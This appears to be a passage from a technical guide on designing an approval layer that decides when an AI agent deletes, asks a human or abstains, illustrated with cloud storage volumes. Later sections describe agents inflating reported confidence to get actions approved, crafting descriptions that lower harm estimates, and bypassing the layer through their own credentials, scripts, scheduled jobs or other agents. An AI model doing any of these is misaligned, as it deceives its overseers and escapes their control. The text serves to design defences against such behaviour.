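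Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. They consider the robot practically useless, even though it would probably never do anything its owner didn't want. An agent can avoid this problem by acting alone on minor, reversible steps and by grouping similar questions, such as those about 12 test volumes from one finished project. Grouping works only if the owner can still reject a single volume. In severe cases, the agent can ask the reviewer to name the service or team that last used the volume before it shows its recommendation, which makes it harder to approve by habit.

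### What to hand over

A perfectly rational reviewer can still make a bad decision for lack of information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and the agent knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

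| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks but doesn't reveal the type of code, the human's best policy is to approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. Acting without asking can therefore be better than asking, even though the human is rational and asking carries no penalty. If the agent reports the type of code, the human can approve exactly the two good combinations, and the average is 2.

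Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. A message that conveys only part of it has no such guarantee, and in some of their games, allowing the agent a slightly richer message makes it optimal to defer less often. In practice the limit is usually the time the reviewer has for reading. The handover should therefore start with the facts that the reviewer probably lacks and that could change the ruling. For the storage volume, it should contain:

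- the exact command, the volume's identifier and the account it belongs to
- who asked for the deletion, and why
- the evidence on both sides, with its source and date, including checks that the agent could not make
- the estimate of p, and the main way in which it could be wrong (for example, a monthly job that leaves the log quiet)
- what each mistake would cost, and whether a tested backup exists
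- the other options, such as detaching the volume for a week
- the deadline, and what will happen if nobody answers

A request like "The agent is 95% sure this volume is unused. Approve?" leaves out nearly all of this and encourages routine approval. The reviewer should also know why the layer escalated the case. In the file example, where the agent asks only about modern code, a human can infer from the question that the code is modern only if they know the agent's policy.

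### When nobody answers

The designer must choose what the layer does if no answer comes before it sends the question. Suppose p is 0.95 and a perfectly reliable owner answers 70% of questions, whether or not the volume is in use. If the layer abstains when there is no answer, asking is worth 0.7 × 9.5 − 2 = 4.65. If it deletes the volume instead, asking is worth only 0.15. Detaching the volume for a week, the reversible option from the earlier example, is worth 7.05 at this p. Using that as the default raises the value of asking to about 6.8. Detaching without asking would be slightly better, because this owner often doesn't answer.

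Silence can be evidence if the owner has read the message. If owners answer 90% of questions about volumes in use and 60% of questions about unused ones, silence is four times as likely for an unused volume, and it raises p from 0.95 to 0.987. Deletion would then have an expected utility of 3.5. But an owner who is on holiday or has left the company would be silent either way, so p stays at 0.95 and deletion has an expected utility of −15. A timeout should therefore not count as approval for an irreversible action. A 0.1% cap would block the deletion at either value of p.

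When abstaining is also harmful, as with the disk that is about to fill up, the layer should pass the question to a second reviewer while there is still time to act. The handover should name that reviewer in advance. If the owner approves the deletion three days later, the agent should repeat its quick checks before deleting anything.

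## When the computed expected utility misleads

The layer computes expected utilities from estimates, so comparing them is reliable only under certain conditions. The table lists each condition and the usual sign that it does not hold.

| Condition | How its failure shows | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities are right near the thresholds | Unreviewed deletions destroy more volumes than the layer predicted | Recalibrate near the threshold, separately for each kind of volume |
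| The true state is on the list | Events that every hypothesis makes very unlikely, or harm that fits no state | Add a catch-all hypothesis, and add states after incidents |
| Selection does not inflate the estimates | The chosen actions regularly turn out worse than estimated | Shrink the estimates towards a prior |
| Conditions still match the records | The mix of signals changes | Re-estimate the base rate and collect new outcomes |
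| Outcomes are available for every kind of case | Whole classes of request have no known outcome | Send a random sample to a reviewer |
| Outsiders cannot write the evidence | Signals that are easy to forge disagree with those that are not | Rely on records that outsiders cannot change |
| The agent gains nothing by exaggerating | Its reports bunch just above the threshold | Give its reports little weight |
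| No unverifiable figure dominates | One entry in the table settles every choice | Handle extreme outcomes by rule |
| Every action passes through the layer | The cloud provider's log contains deletions that the layer's log lacks | Keep credentials away from the agent |

### Calibration where the choice changes

An error in p does harm only if it changes the choice. If the evidence supports p = 0.90 and the layer computes 0.95, it asks the owner, which is still the right choice. If the evidence supports 0.990 and the layer computes 0.998, it deletes the volume, which is worse than asking by 2.9 on average.

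Shaikh derives a limit on the damage for the choice between finishing an answer and handing it to a stronger model. The argument applies to any two options whose expected costs are linear in the probability. Let b be the probability supported by the evidence, b̂ the probability the layer computes, and τ (tau) the threshold at which both options have the same expected cost.

1. The difference between the two expected costs is zero at τ and changes by L for each unit of probability, where L is the loss from an error. Choosing the wrong option therefore costs L × |b − τ|.
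2. The layer chooses the wrong option only if b and b̂ are on opposite sides of τ. In that case τ lies between them, so |b − τ| is at most |b − b̂|.
3. Averaging over all cases gives

expected excess cost ≤ L × average of |b − b̂|

In the storage case, deleting is better than asking by 490p − 488, so L is 490. For the volume above, the bound is 490 × 0.008 = 3.92, compared with the actual 2.9. An average error of half a percentage point allows an excess loss of up to 2.45 per request, which is more than the loss from asking about every volume. For this bound alone to guarantee an excess below 0.1, the average error would have to be below about 0.02 percentage points.

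The bound holds only at the threshold where the two costs are equal. Shaikh claimed it for every threshold in an earlier draft of his paper, but retracts the claim in the current version and gives a counterexample. The bound can also fail for storage volumes. Suppose a team has set the threshold at 0.95 instead of 0.996, the evidence supports b = 0.949 and the layer computes b̂ = 0.951. The layer deletes the volume, which is 23 worse than asking, although the bound is only 490 × 0.002 = 0.98. At any threshold where the costs differ, the bound needs an extra term, which is the cost difference at that threshold (here 22.5) multiplied by the probability that b and b̂ fall on opposite sides of it.

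A low average calibration error does not guarantee a low excess cost, partly because the average can obscure errors concentrated in a small group of cases. Suppose the layer's probabilities are exact for 95% of requests, but for the other 5% it assigns a probability of 0.998 that a volume is unused when only 98% of those volumes are. The expected calibration error is only 0.05 × 0.018 = 0.0009, but the layer deletes every volume in that 5% without asking and loses 7.8 per volume compared with asking.

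Errors can also cancel out among cases that receive the same probability. Suppose the layer gives 0.997 to a batch of volumes, and 99.7% of them are unused, so the calibration error is zero. But 80% of the batch are test volumes, of which 99.9% are unused, and 20% are production volumes, of which 98.9% are unused. The layer should ask about the production volumes, but it ignores the account type and so loses about 3.4 on each.

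Shaikh proves that the calibration error can never exceed the average of |b − b̂|, so a large calibration error proves there is a problem, but a small one doesn't rule one out. Shaikh recommends the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), because it also penalises a layer for ignoring useful evidence. At very high thresholds, though, this penalty is hard to see. For the batch above, the layer that ignores the account type scores 0.002991, and one that used it would score 0.002975. Checking test and production volumes separately would reveal the problem much sooner.

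The most damaging cases are failures that look like successes. Shaikh reran the handover simulation after giving some of the weaker model's failures the same kind of signals as its successes. The share of correct final answers fell from 95.2% without these disguised failures to 85.7% when they made up 30% of failures, or about 12% of all queries. The policy also handed over fewer queries, 37% instead of 47%, although the weaker model was wrong just as often. Raising the threshold would not separate the disguised failures from the successes, because their signals match. Wrongly assuming that successive signals were independent did much less harm, raising the combined cost of computing and errors only from 0.153 to 0.158 per query.

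Real models show a similar pattern. In Shaikh's test of two coding models, the smaller one was on average less certain of its next token on tasks it went on to fail. But between about 25% and 55% of the way through its answers, this difference disappeared and briefly reversed. Accumulating the evidence over the whole answer helped, because the running estimate still included the earlier evidence.

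More labelled runs bring b̂ closer to b, but halving the error takes about four times as many runs. In another simulation, the average error fell from 0.0029 with 25 labelled runs to 0.00021 with 3,200. With a loss of 490, these errors could add a loss of up to 1.4 per case with 25 runs and 0.1 with 3,200. The simulated signals were far more informative than an agent's usually are.

### Decision calibration

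With two states, a designer can check calibration by comparing one probability with one frequency. The check gets harder with more states, such as "unused", "in use with a backup", "in use without a backup" and "unused but needed for a court case". Full calibration requires that, among cases given the same set of probabilities, each state occurs as often as predicted. The number of different sets and the amount of data needed to check them can both grow exponentially with the number of states.

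Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose a weaker requirement that concerns only the decisions someone will make with the probabilities. Predictions have *decision calibration* if, for every loss function and decision rule in a chosen set,

average loss computed from the stated probabilities = average loss that occurs

Suppose the layer deletes 2,000 volumes without asking and gives them an average probability of 0.2% of being in use. It predicts that four were in use, for a loss of 1,960. If ten were in use, the loss is 4,900, and the predictions fail the test for this rule. The predictions don't need to be accurate about finer distinctions that would never change what the layer does.

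Decision calibration lets the decision maker predict the average loss in advance, which is useful when outcomes are observed late or never. It also ensures that minimising the computed expected loss does at least as well, on average, as following a rule designed for any other loss function in the set.

Zhao and colleagues show that several older kinds of calibration are special cases. *Confidence calibration*, which checks only the probability of the most likely answer, is what Chow's rule requires when all errors are equally bad. It is not enough for the storage case, because it pools volumes that the layer rates 95% likely to be unused with volumes that it rates 95% likely to be in use. Underconfidence about the second group could offset overconfidence about the first, and only the overconfidence can lead to a destructive deletion.

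One correction method searches for the decision rule with the largest gaps between predicted and actual frequencies. It groups the cases by the action this rule would choose, shifts the probabilities in each group by the group's average error, and repeats until no large gap remains. The amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and states.

The correction method was tested on a program that sorts images of skin lesions into seven conditions. In an example where a hospital uses the program's probabilities to decide whom to treat, the actual loss was generally much greater than the predicted loss, and the correction made the two nearly equal. Across 500 random loss functions with three actions, the gap shrank within about five rounds of correction, but the decisions improved only slightly. The benefit was smaller with 1,000 categories of everyday images, where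 the method was also more likely to overfit. The method is therefore better at showing an operator how much loss to expect than at reducing that loss.

The guarantee applies to averages, so a hospital cannot use it to promise an individual patient a low expected loss. It also covers only rules based solely on the stated probabilities. The layer that gives 0.997 to both test and production volumes counts as calibrated because it predicts the right total number of destroyed volumes, even though a rule that also used the account type would do better. Preventing this requires calibration within every recognisable group, which researchers call *multicalibration*.

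In practice the two losses can only be approximately equal, and the permitted difference grows with the largest possible loss. If that loss is 490, a tolerance of 1% allows an error of about 4.9 per request. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient in general, although this should matter little for a layer with only a few states.

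### When every hypothesis is wrong

Bayes' rule always distributes 100% of the probability among the hypotheses on a list, however badly they all fit. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing from the list and the observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to it in *relative entropy*, which measures how much worse a theory predicts the data, on average, than the truth does.

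Suppose the layer is estimating what share of volumes with quiet logs are in use, and the designer has given it only two hypotheses, 0.1% and 5%, with equal priors. The true figure is 1%. After 100 cases, one of them in use, the odds favour 0.1% by about 3 to 1. After 1,000 cases, with ten in use, they favour it by about 43,000 to 1. The layer then assigns almost all the probability to a figure that is ten times too low, so it deletes these volumes without asking and loses an average of 2.9 on each. More data only increase the probability it assigns to the wrong figure.

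Comparing the leading hypothesis's predictions with the data reveals a problem that the posterior does not show. If only 0.1% of the volumes were in use, the chance of finding ten or more in use among 1,000 would be roughly one in ten million. A layer should therefore regularly check how probable the data are under its leading hypothesis, as well as how that hypothesis compares with the others.

A catch-all hypothesis can automate this check. Suppose the designer gives "none of these" a prior probability of 1%, with a uniform prior over all possible rates. After the same 1,000 cases, the catch-all has a posterior of about 99.5% and predicts a rate of 1.1%, so the layer asks the owner. When one of the specific hypotheses fits, the catch-all has little influence, because it spreads its predictions so widely that its probability falls.

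An agent's checks cannot reveal a missing state that produces the same evidence as one on its list. Suppose nobody uses a storage volume, but the company must keep it for a court case. The log shows no activity, no service is attached, and a trial disconnection triggers no alarm. The state "unused" predicts all these results, so each check raises its probability. If the agent deletes the volume, the mistake appears only when a lawyer asks for the data. The designer has to add the state "unused but must be kept" and a check that can detect it, such as a search of the legal department's register. Incident reports are a good source of missing states, and so are owners' refusals to approve an action, if the decision layer records the reasons.

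Messages from agents cause a related problem. Papamarkou and colleagues say a key limitation of their proposal is that an observation model for such complex messages may be wrong. An agent can write "nothing seems to depend on this volume" after checking every service or none, and a model that uses only the wording treats both cases the same.

### The highest of many noisy estimates

When an agent proposes several actions, the layer picks the one with the highest estimated value, and that estimate tends to be too high. Suppose an agent suggests 20 ways to speed up a server, all worth exactly 0, and the layer's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the 20 averages about 1.87, even though the chosen action is worth 0. The layer will also almost never abstain, because all 20 estimates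 fall below 0 only about once in a million decisions.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen action's estimated value is at least as high as the truly best action's, and its true value is no higher. The chosen action is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the truly best action, whose overestimate is zero on average.

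The curse grows with the number of options. For options of equal value, the average overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks when the options' true values differ. With three options whose true values are 1 apart, the overestimate is 0.54, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. The 2006 article gave 0.22 for this case, but Smith and Winkler (2007) reported in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* that their simulation had contained an error and that the effect fades more slowly than they had said.

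Errors that the estimates share affect the ranking less, because they raise or lower all the estimates together. They can still distort the comparison with abstaining, whose value is known to be exactly 0.

The remedy is *shrinkage*, which moves each estimate towards what was plausible beforehand. If the true values of such actions are normally distributed around a mean m, the revised estimate is

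m + w × (estimate − m)

where w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If all the actions are worth 0, the true values have no variance, w is 0, and every revised estimate is 0. If the true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as the errors do, then w is one half. The best of 20 estimates is then 2.64 on average, while the action it belongs to is worth 1.32, which is what halving the estimate gives. If asking an expert is worth 2, the layer should usually ask, but the unrevised estimates would usually lead it to act.

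Shrinkage can also change the ranking of actions. Suppose the true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. One action has an estimate of 8 with an error standard deviation of 2, and another has an estimate of 10 with an error standard deviation of 10. Shrinkage reduces the estimates to 6.9 and 2.0, so the first action is better. When all the errors are the same size, shrinkage preserves the order of the actions and matters only when comparing them with abstaining or escalating.

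*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's explanation that the decision maker should choose by the average true value given the estimates, not by the estimates themselves. A correctly computed posterior expected utility is already such an average, so it needs no further shrinkage. The curse affects a layer that treats a noisy estimate as if it were a posterior expected utility.

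Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior. A designer can use results from similar past actions, or estimate the prior from the current batch. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the data help to determine the prior. For example, if the 20 estimates have a variance of 1.25 and their errors have a variance of 1, the true values have a variance of about 0.25, and w is 0.2. But with only 20 estimates, a variance of 1.25 could easily arise even if the actions all had the same true value. A prior that is too pessimistic also makes the layer reject good actions.

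Ben-Haim's alternative needs no prior. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable value and chooses the option whose estimate can be off by the largest multiple of its error and still meet that minimum. If the minimum is 5, the first action above can tolerate (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5 times its error and the second only (10 − 5)/10 = 0.5 times. If the minimum is 9, only the second action's estimate meets it. The choice therefore depends on the minimum, which someone also has to justify.

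A threshold selects overestimates in the same way. Suppose an agent searches 1,000 volumes, each with a true 0.99 probability of being unused, and the layer's estimates have an error of 0.5 in log-odds. The layer should ask about all of them, but it will delete the 36 or so whose estimates exceed 0.996 by chance. If an agent can submit the same volume 20 times and get a fresh estimate each time, the volume has about a 52% chance of passing at least once. The layer should keep its first estimate, or average the repeated ones, unless the agent supplies new evidence.

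### When conditions change

An agent's own work can make its records out of date. The company's records put the share of unused volumes at 90%, but once the agent has deleted most of the obvious ones, perhaps only half of the volumes in new requests are unused. When the log is quiet and a trial disconnection raises no alarm, the layer still computes p = 0.9993, although the correct figure is now 0.9937. It therefore deletes the volume when it should ask. About one in 158 of these deletions destroys a volume in use, compared with the one in 1,400 implied by the layer's figure.

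Complaints about lost data may take months to arrive, but the share of logs showing traffic changes as soon as the share of unused volumes does. It was 27% when 90% of the volumes were unused, and it rises to 55% when half are. If the logs still have the same error rates as signals of use, the designer can calculate the new base rate of unused volumes from the share of logs showing traffic alone.

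The same 55% could have another cause. If 90% of the volumes are still unused, but a new virus scanner now causes traffic on about half of those, the base rate hasn't changed but the observation model is wrong. Unlabelled signals can show that something has changed, but the designer needs some new cases with known outcomes to find out what. Until then, the layer should send the affected cases to a reviewer.

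Bengio and colleagues' bound for dependent data also loses its guarantee here if every hypothesis on the list assumes a fixed base rate.

### Outcomes recorded only where the agent acted

The layer's choices determine which outcomes it learns about. Suppose it estimates a 0.15 probability that a volume with "archive" in its name is unused, when 95% of such volumes are. It abstains every time, so nobody investigates and the records never contradict the estimate. The company forgoes the 7.5 that asking would have been worth on each volume.

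Asking about volumes chosen at random corrects this error. By the layer's figures, asking about an archive volume is worth −0.5, so asking about one in 20 lowers the average by only 0.025 per volume. After 20 answers, of which about 19 will be "unused", the estimate will have changed completely.

The designer must then weight each answer by the number of requests it represents. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, the layer escalates 400, of which 360 concern unused volumes. It abstains on the other 600 but sends the owner a random 30 of them, of which 18 concern unused volumes. Pooling the answers without weights gives 378 out of 430, or 88%. But each of the 30 represents 20 requests, so the correct estimate is (360 + 18 × 20)/1,000 = 72%.

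Deleting a volume, by contrast, destroys the evidence about whether the deletion was right. Keeping snapshots of a random sample of deleted volumes for several months would show whether anything tries to use those volumes. The layer should never delete volumes at random to gather data, because the owner can provide the same information without the loss.

### Evidence planted by an adversary

Likelihood ratios come from past records, so they are reliable only if future evidence arises in the same way. Suppose 40% of unused volumes are labelled "safe to delete", and 1% of volumes in use carry the same label by mistake. The label then has a likelihood ratio of 40. It raises the odds that a volume is unused from 9:1 to 360:1, so p is 0.997 and the layer deletes the volume.

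Now suppose attackers have added this label to 5% of the in-use volumes that reach the layer. The likelihood ratio falls to 6.7 and p to 0.984, so the layer should ask. In general, if attackers plant a signal on a share *a* of volumes in use, its likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/*a*. With a prior of 0.90, deletion needs a likelihood ratio of at least 27, so a label that attackers have planted on more than about 3.7% of volumes in use cannot justify deletion by itself.

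Averages of this kind can understate the danger because attackers choose their targets. An attacker who wants a particular volume deleted will make sure it has the label, so the label is then no evidence that the volume is unused. Once attackers know that a signal works, they will use it more often than the records suggest. The layer should base unreviewed deletions on facts that the requester cannot edit, such as the cloud provider's own list of attachments. A conflict between such a fact and an editable label is a good reason to escalate.

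An attacker can also target the program that turns evidence into probabilities. Bengio and colleagues point out that neural networks are vulnerable to inputs designed to mislead them, so a learned estimate of harm would need a cautious correction. The agent itself can produce such inputs. If its training rewards it for getting actions approved, it may learn which descriptions of an action lead to low estimates of harm.

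### An agent that misreports its confidence

The records can show how much an agent exaggerates, and recalibration can correct for it, as long as the exaggeration stays constant. It may change once the agent's reports affect what it is allowed to do. An agent rewarded for each completed task can learn to report 0.997 for every volume, even if nobody designed it to deceive. Its reports then carry no information, but the layer still gives them the weight justified by earlier reports. A cluster of reports just above the threshold and a sudden rise in reported confidence after a model update are both warning signs.

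One remedy is to reward accurate reports. If the penalty is the Brier score, the agent minimises its expected penalty by reporting the true probability p, and reporting r instead adds exactly (r − p)². But this incentive is tiny near a high threshold. An agent that reports 0.997 when the true probability is 0.98 adds only 0.0003 to its expected penalty, so a reward of 0.001 for each deletion that goes ahead would make the exaggeration worthwhile. A logarithmic penalty adds about 0.021 for the same exaggeration, because it penalises confident errors more heavily.

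The decision is safer when it depends little on the agent's own report. The layer can run the checks itself, keep the threshold out of the agent's instructions, and refit the observation model whenever the agent changes. It can also use the report only to increase caution, since an agent with an incentive to get its action approved has no reason to understate its confidence.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

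A designer may want the table to include a very rare disaster, such as a deletion that brings down the whole company. Suppose its loss is one billion. At a probability of one in ten million, it subtracts 100 from the expected utility of deletion, so the layer never deletes anything. At one in ten billion, it subtracts only 0.1 and hardly matters. Whether the layer ever deletes anything therefore depends on an estimate that nobody can realistically check. To be 95% confident that the probability is below even one in ten million, the company would need about 30 million deletions without a disaster.

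Very small probabilities are also more likely to be wrong than accurate. Suppose an analysis puts the risk at one in a billion, but one in 10,000 such analyses contains a serious mistake, and the average risk in those cases is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure.

The same arithmetic lets a user manipulate the layer with a large enough claim. Suppose a user writes that the company will lose ten billion unless the agent deletes the volume. If the layer gives this a probability of one in a million, deletion gains 10,000 in expected utility, which outweighs the loss of 490 even if the volume is certainly in use. To prevent this, the layer must assign probabilities that fall faster than the claimed amount rises. Larger claims then add less expected utility, as happens when the probability falls with the square of the amount, whereas if it falls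 only with the square root, a large enough claim will still outweigh the loss.

Papamarkou and colleagues suggest treating utilities as uncertain too, and updating them from feedback. Feedback can help settle whether destroying a volume should count as a loss of 245 or 980, but there is none for a disaster that has never happened. Decision calibration doesn't help either, because the error it permits grows with the largest loss. If the largest loss is one billion, a tolerance of 0.1% permits an error of one million.

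A harm cap would block the deletion in the user's message, because the cap ignores claimed benefits. It would not stop the rare disaster, whose probability is far below any practical cap. An operator can instead list the catastrophic outcomes and prohibit the actions that could cause them, or require a reviewer for those actions however low the estimated risk. A designer can also limit the size of all utilities, which prevents one entry from dominating the table but makes the layer treat every loss beyond the limit as equally bad.

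### Actions that bypass the layer

The decision layer governs only the actions submitted to it. If the agent has its own credentials for the cloud provider, it can delete the volume directly and bypass the calculation. It can also write a script that deletes volumes and submit only the command to run it, schedule a job for later, or ask another agent to do the work. In several incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, agents exceeded the scope their operators had authorised.

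Only the approval layer should hold the credentials for consequential actions, so that the agent can only make requests. Before approving a script, the layer should check what the script would do. The operator can find any remaining gaps by comparing the provider's log of deletions with the layer's log of approvals. A deletion that appears only in the provider's log bypassed the layer, and the operator should close that route before adjusting any threshold.

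## Testing the decision layer

A test of the decision layer has to score its choices as well as its probabilities, because a layer can be well calibrated and still choose badly, as the batch that mixed test and production volumes showed. The test needs requests whose true state is known. The designer should not use these requests to estimate likelihood ratios or set thresholds, because a layer usually does better on the cases used to build it.

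### Regret against the best choice

The *regret* of a choice is the utility of the best permitted action, given the true state, minus the utility of the action the layer took. If the volume is unused, the regret is 0 for deleting it, 2 for asking a reliable owner and 10 for abstaining. If it is in use, the regret is 490 for deleting, 2 for asking and 0 for abstaining. Suppose a layer makes these choices on 1,000 test requests:

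| Choice | Unused volumes | Volumes in use | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 599 | 1 | 490 |
| Ask the owner | 297 | 83 | 760 |
| Abstain | 4 | 16 | 40 |
| All | 900 | 100 | 1,290 |

The layer's average regret is 1.29. A layer that works from uncertain evidence can't reach zero, so the designer needs simple policies for comparison. On the same requests, always asking the owner has an average regret of 2, always abstaining 9 and always deleting 49. A layer with an average regret above 2 is therefore worse than always asking. Scoring choices only as right or wrong would hide these differences, since always deleting is right 90% of the time despite having the highest regret.

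The average is very noisy, because the single wrong deletion accounts for 0.49 of the 1.29. When a test finds one rare event, the 95% interval for the expected number of such events runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. The layer's true average regret could therefore be from about 0.8 to 3.5, so the test doesn't show that the layer beats always asking.

The designer can reduce the noise by testing more volumes in use than would normally occur and giving each one less weight. Suppose the test includes 1,000 volumes in use, each counting as a tenth of a case, and the layer deletes ten of them. If its other choices occur in the same proportions as before, the average regret is still 1.29, but the interval narrows to roughly 1.0 to 1.7. The additional volumes must come from the same kinds of request as the originals, because volumes that are obviously in use would make the layer look safer than it is.

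### Error rate against the share of cases handled

A layer that asks about every volume never deletes one on its own by mistake, so its error rate means little without the share of requests that it handles alone. The designer can compute both for several thresholds from one test. These invented figures are for 10,000 requests:

| Delete without asking above | Share deleted without asking | Wrong deletions | Error rate | Error rate among the cases this step adds |
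|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 30% | 1 of 3,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 0.996 | 60% | 9 of 6,000 | 0.15% | 0.27% |
| 0.98 | 75% | 27 of 7,500 | 0.36% | 1.2% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.996 to 0.98 adds 1,500 deletions with an error rate of 1.2%, above the storage case's limit of 0.41%. These deletions have an average regret of 5.9, compared with 2 for asking. An operator who looked only at the overall error rate might miss this loss and choose 0.98, because the easy cases keep the overall rate at 0.36%, which is below the limit.

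The last column also tests calibration near the threshold. For volumes with p between 0.996 and 0.999, the layer predicts an error rate between 0.1% and 0.4%, and the observed rate of 0.27% is within that range. But this rate comes from eight errors, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.12% to 0.53%, so even 3,000 cases in this band are too few to rule out an error rate above the limit.

### How many cases the test needs

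The layer may delete without asking if the chance of a mistake is below 2/490, or about 0.41%. If the true error rate is e, the chance that n independent deletions are all correct is (1 − e)^n. To rule out an error rate of e or more with 95% confidence, the designer needs enough clean cases to make this chance at most 5%:

(1 − e)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/e

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For e = 2/490, the answer is about 735 cases without an error. Any errors raise the number:

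| Wrong deletions in the test | Cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 735 |
| 1 | About 1,160 |
| 2 | About 1,540 |
| 3 | About 1,900 |

A good layer can easily fail a test of the minimum size. If its true error rate is 0.2%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting 735 deletions right in a row. To give such a layer about an 80% chance of passing, the designer needs about 4,800 cases and can allow up to 12 errors. The designer should set both numbers before the test begins, because adding cases until the result looks good gives a bad layer several chances to pass.

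Only volumes that the layer would delete without asking count towards the total. If that is 60% of requests, reaching 735 deletions takes about 1,225 requests. Testing only the band between 0.996 and 0.999, which contains 30% of requests, takes about 2,450. If production volumes make up 5% of requests and the layer would delete 60% of those without asking, testing them separately takes about 24,500 requests. Few companies have that many records, so it may be better to keep asking about every production volume.

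The cases must also be independent. If the company shut down one project and abandoned its 735 volumes, deleting them is closer to one case than to 735.

### Paired cases that differ in one fact

Records contain few examples of rare but important situations, so the designer should also write some cases by hand. It is useful to write pairs of cases that differ in only one fact, where the designer knows how that fact affects the right choice.

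| Fact that changes | Choice before | Choice after |
|---|---|---|
| A tested backup exists, then no backup (p = 0.97) | Delete | Ask |
| Loss from a wrong deletion rises from 490 to 4,900 (p = 0.998) | Delete | Ask |
| The owner is available, then has left with no replacement (p = 0.95) | Ask | Abstain |
| The legal register lists no hold, then lists one (p = 0.999) | Delete | Abstain |
| The agent reads the same quiet log once, then twice (p = 0.986) | Ask | Ask |
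| The creation date moves from March to April (p = 0.998) | Delete | Delete |

The last two pairs check that the layer doesn't react to facts that should make little or no difference. A layer passes a pair only if it gets both cases right. A failure shows the designer which fact the layer ignored or weighted too heavily. Because the cases are hand-picked, the share of pairs passed doesn't predict the error rate in normal use.

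### Choosing when the accuracy is given

If a language model makes the final choice, the test has to include the model's decision rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this rule by telling models how accurate a prediction was likely to be. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families on four kinds of prediction: whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate higher.

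A model first made its prediction, then chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. Each case came with an *accuracy signal*, a sentence about how well a simple statistical rule had worked on similar cases. One example was that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied this figure and measured how often each model escalated at each level. They then fitted a straight line to each model's results and defined its *implicit threshold* as the accuracy at which the line reached 50% escalation.

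Under the two-way rule for acting or escalating, each threshold implies a price for errors:

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | No finite price |
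| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No finite price |

A threshold above 100% means that the fitted line stayed above 50% escalation even at perfect accuracy. Size did not predict caution, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one but the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious. An operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would unintentionally have switched to a model that acts as if errors were a fifth as bad. In the storage case an error is 245 times as bad as asking, so all the finite thresholds in the table are far too low.

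DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the accuracy signal and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated as often without the signal as it had with a stated accuracy of 90%, they took its self-estimate to be 90%. These estimates were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The method assumes that a model applies the same threshold with and without the signal, which nobody can observe directly. Averages can also hide large errors in the self-estimates. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80% and its average accuracy 78%, but across conditions its self-estimate ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments.

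They then told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating. They scored a choice as correct if the model escalated when its accuracy was below 75%, or implemented its answer when its accuracy was above 75%.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B, correct choices | GPT-5-mini, correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated as well | 63.9% | 75.8% |
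| More reasoning, no cost stated | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| More reasoning and cost stated | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the cost helped Qwen3.5-9B only when the model also reasoned at length before answering. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but made it escalate less. The runs with more reasoning used 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so their figures are less precise. Even in the best condition, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice in about one in eight cases, although its instructions included both numbers needed for the calculation.

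Training removed nearly all of these errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the signal, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. They trained it on hotels, loans and comments, with cost ratios from 2 to 50, and tested it on those subjects and films. It made the right choice every time in 11 of the 12 combinations of subject and wording, and 98.3% of the time in the other. Without the signal, its score fell to about 84%. The model then invented an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. At a cost ratio of 4, where the right choice depends on the exact accuracy, it was right only 48–68% of the time.

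The near-perfect score therefore comes from a test that leaves out most of the decision layer's work. Because the test supplies the accuracy, the model doesn't have to set a prior, combine dependent signals, notice a missing state or decide whether to check further. It only has to multiply and compare, which ordinary code can do without training. The test also offered only two options, assumed that the reviewer was always right and used fixed, known costs. Its highest cost ratio, 50, corresponds to a threshold of 98%, well below the 99.6% that the storage case requires.

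### Agents that act before they decline

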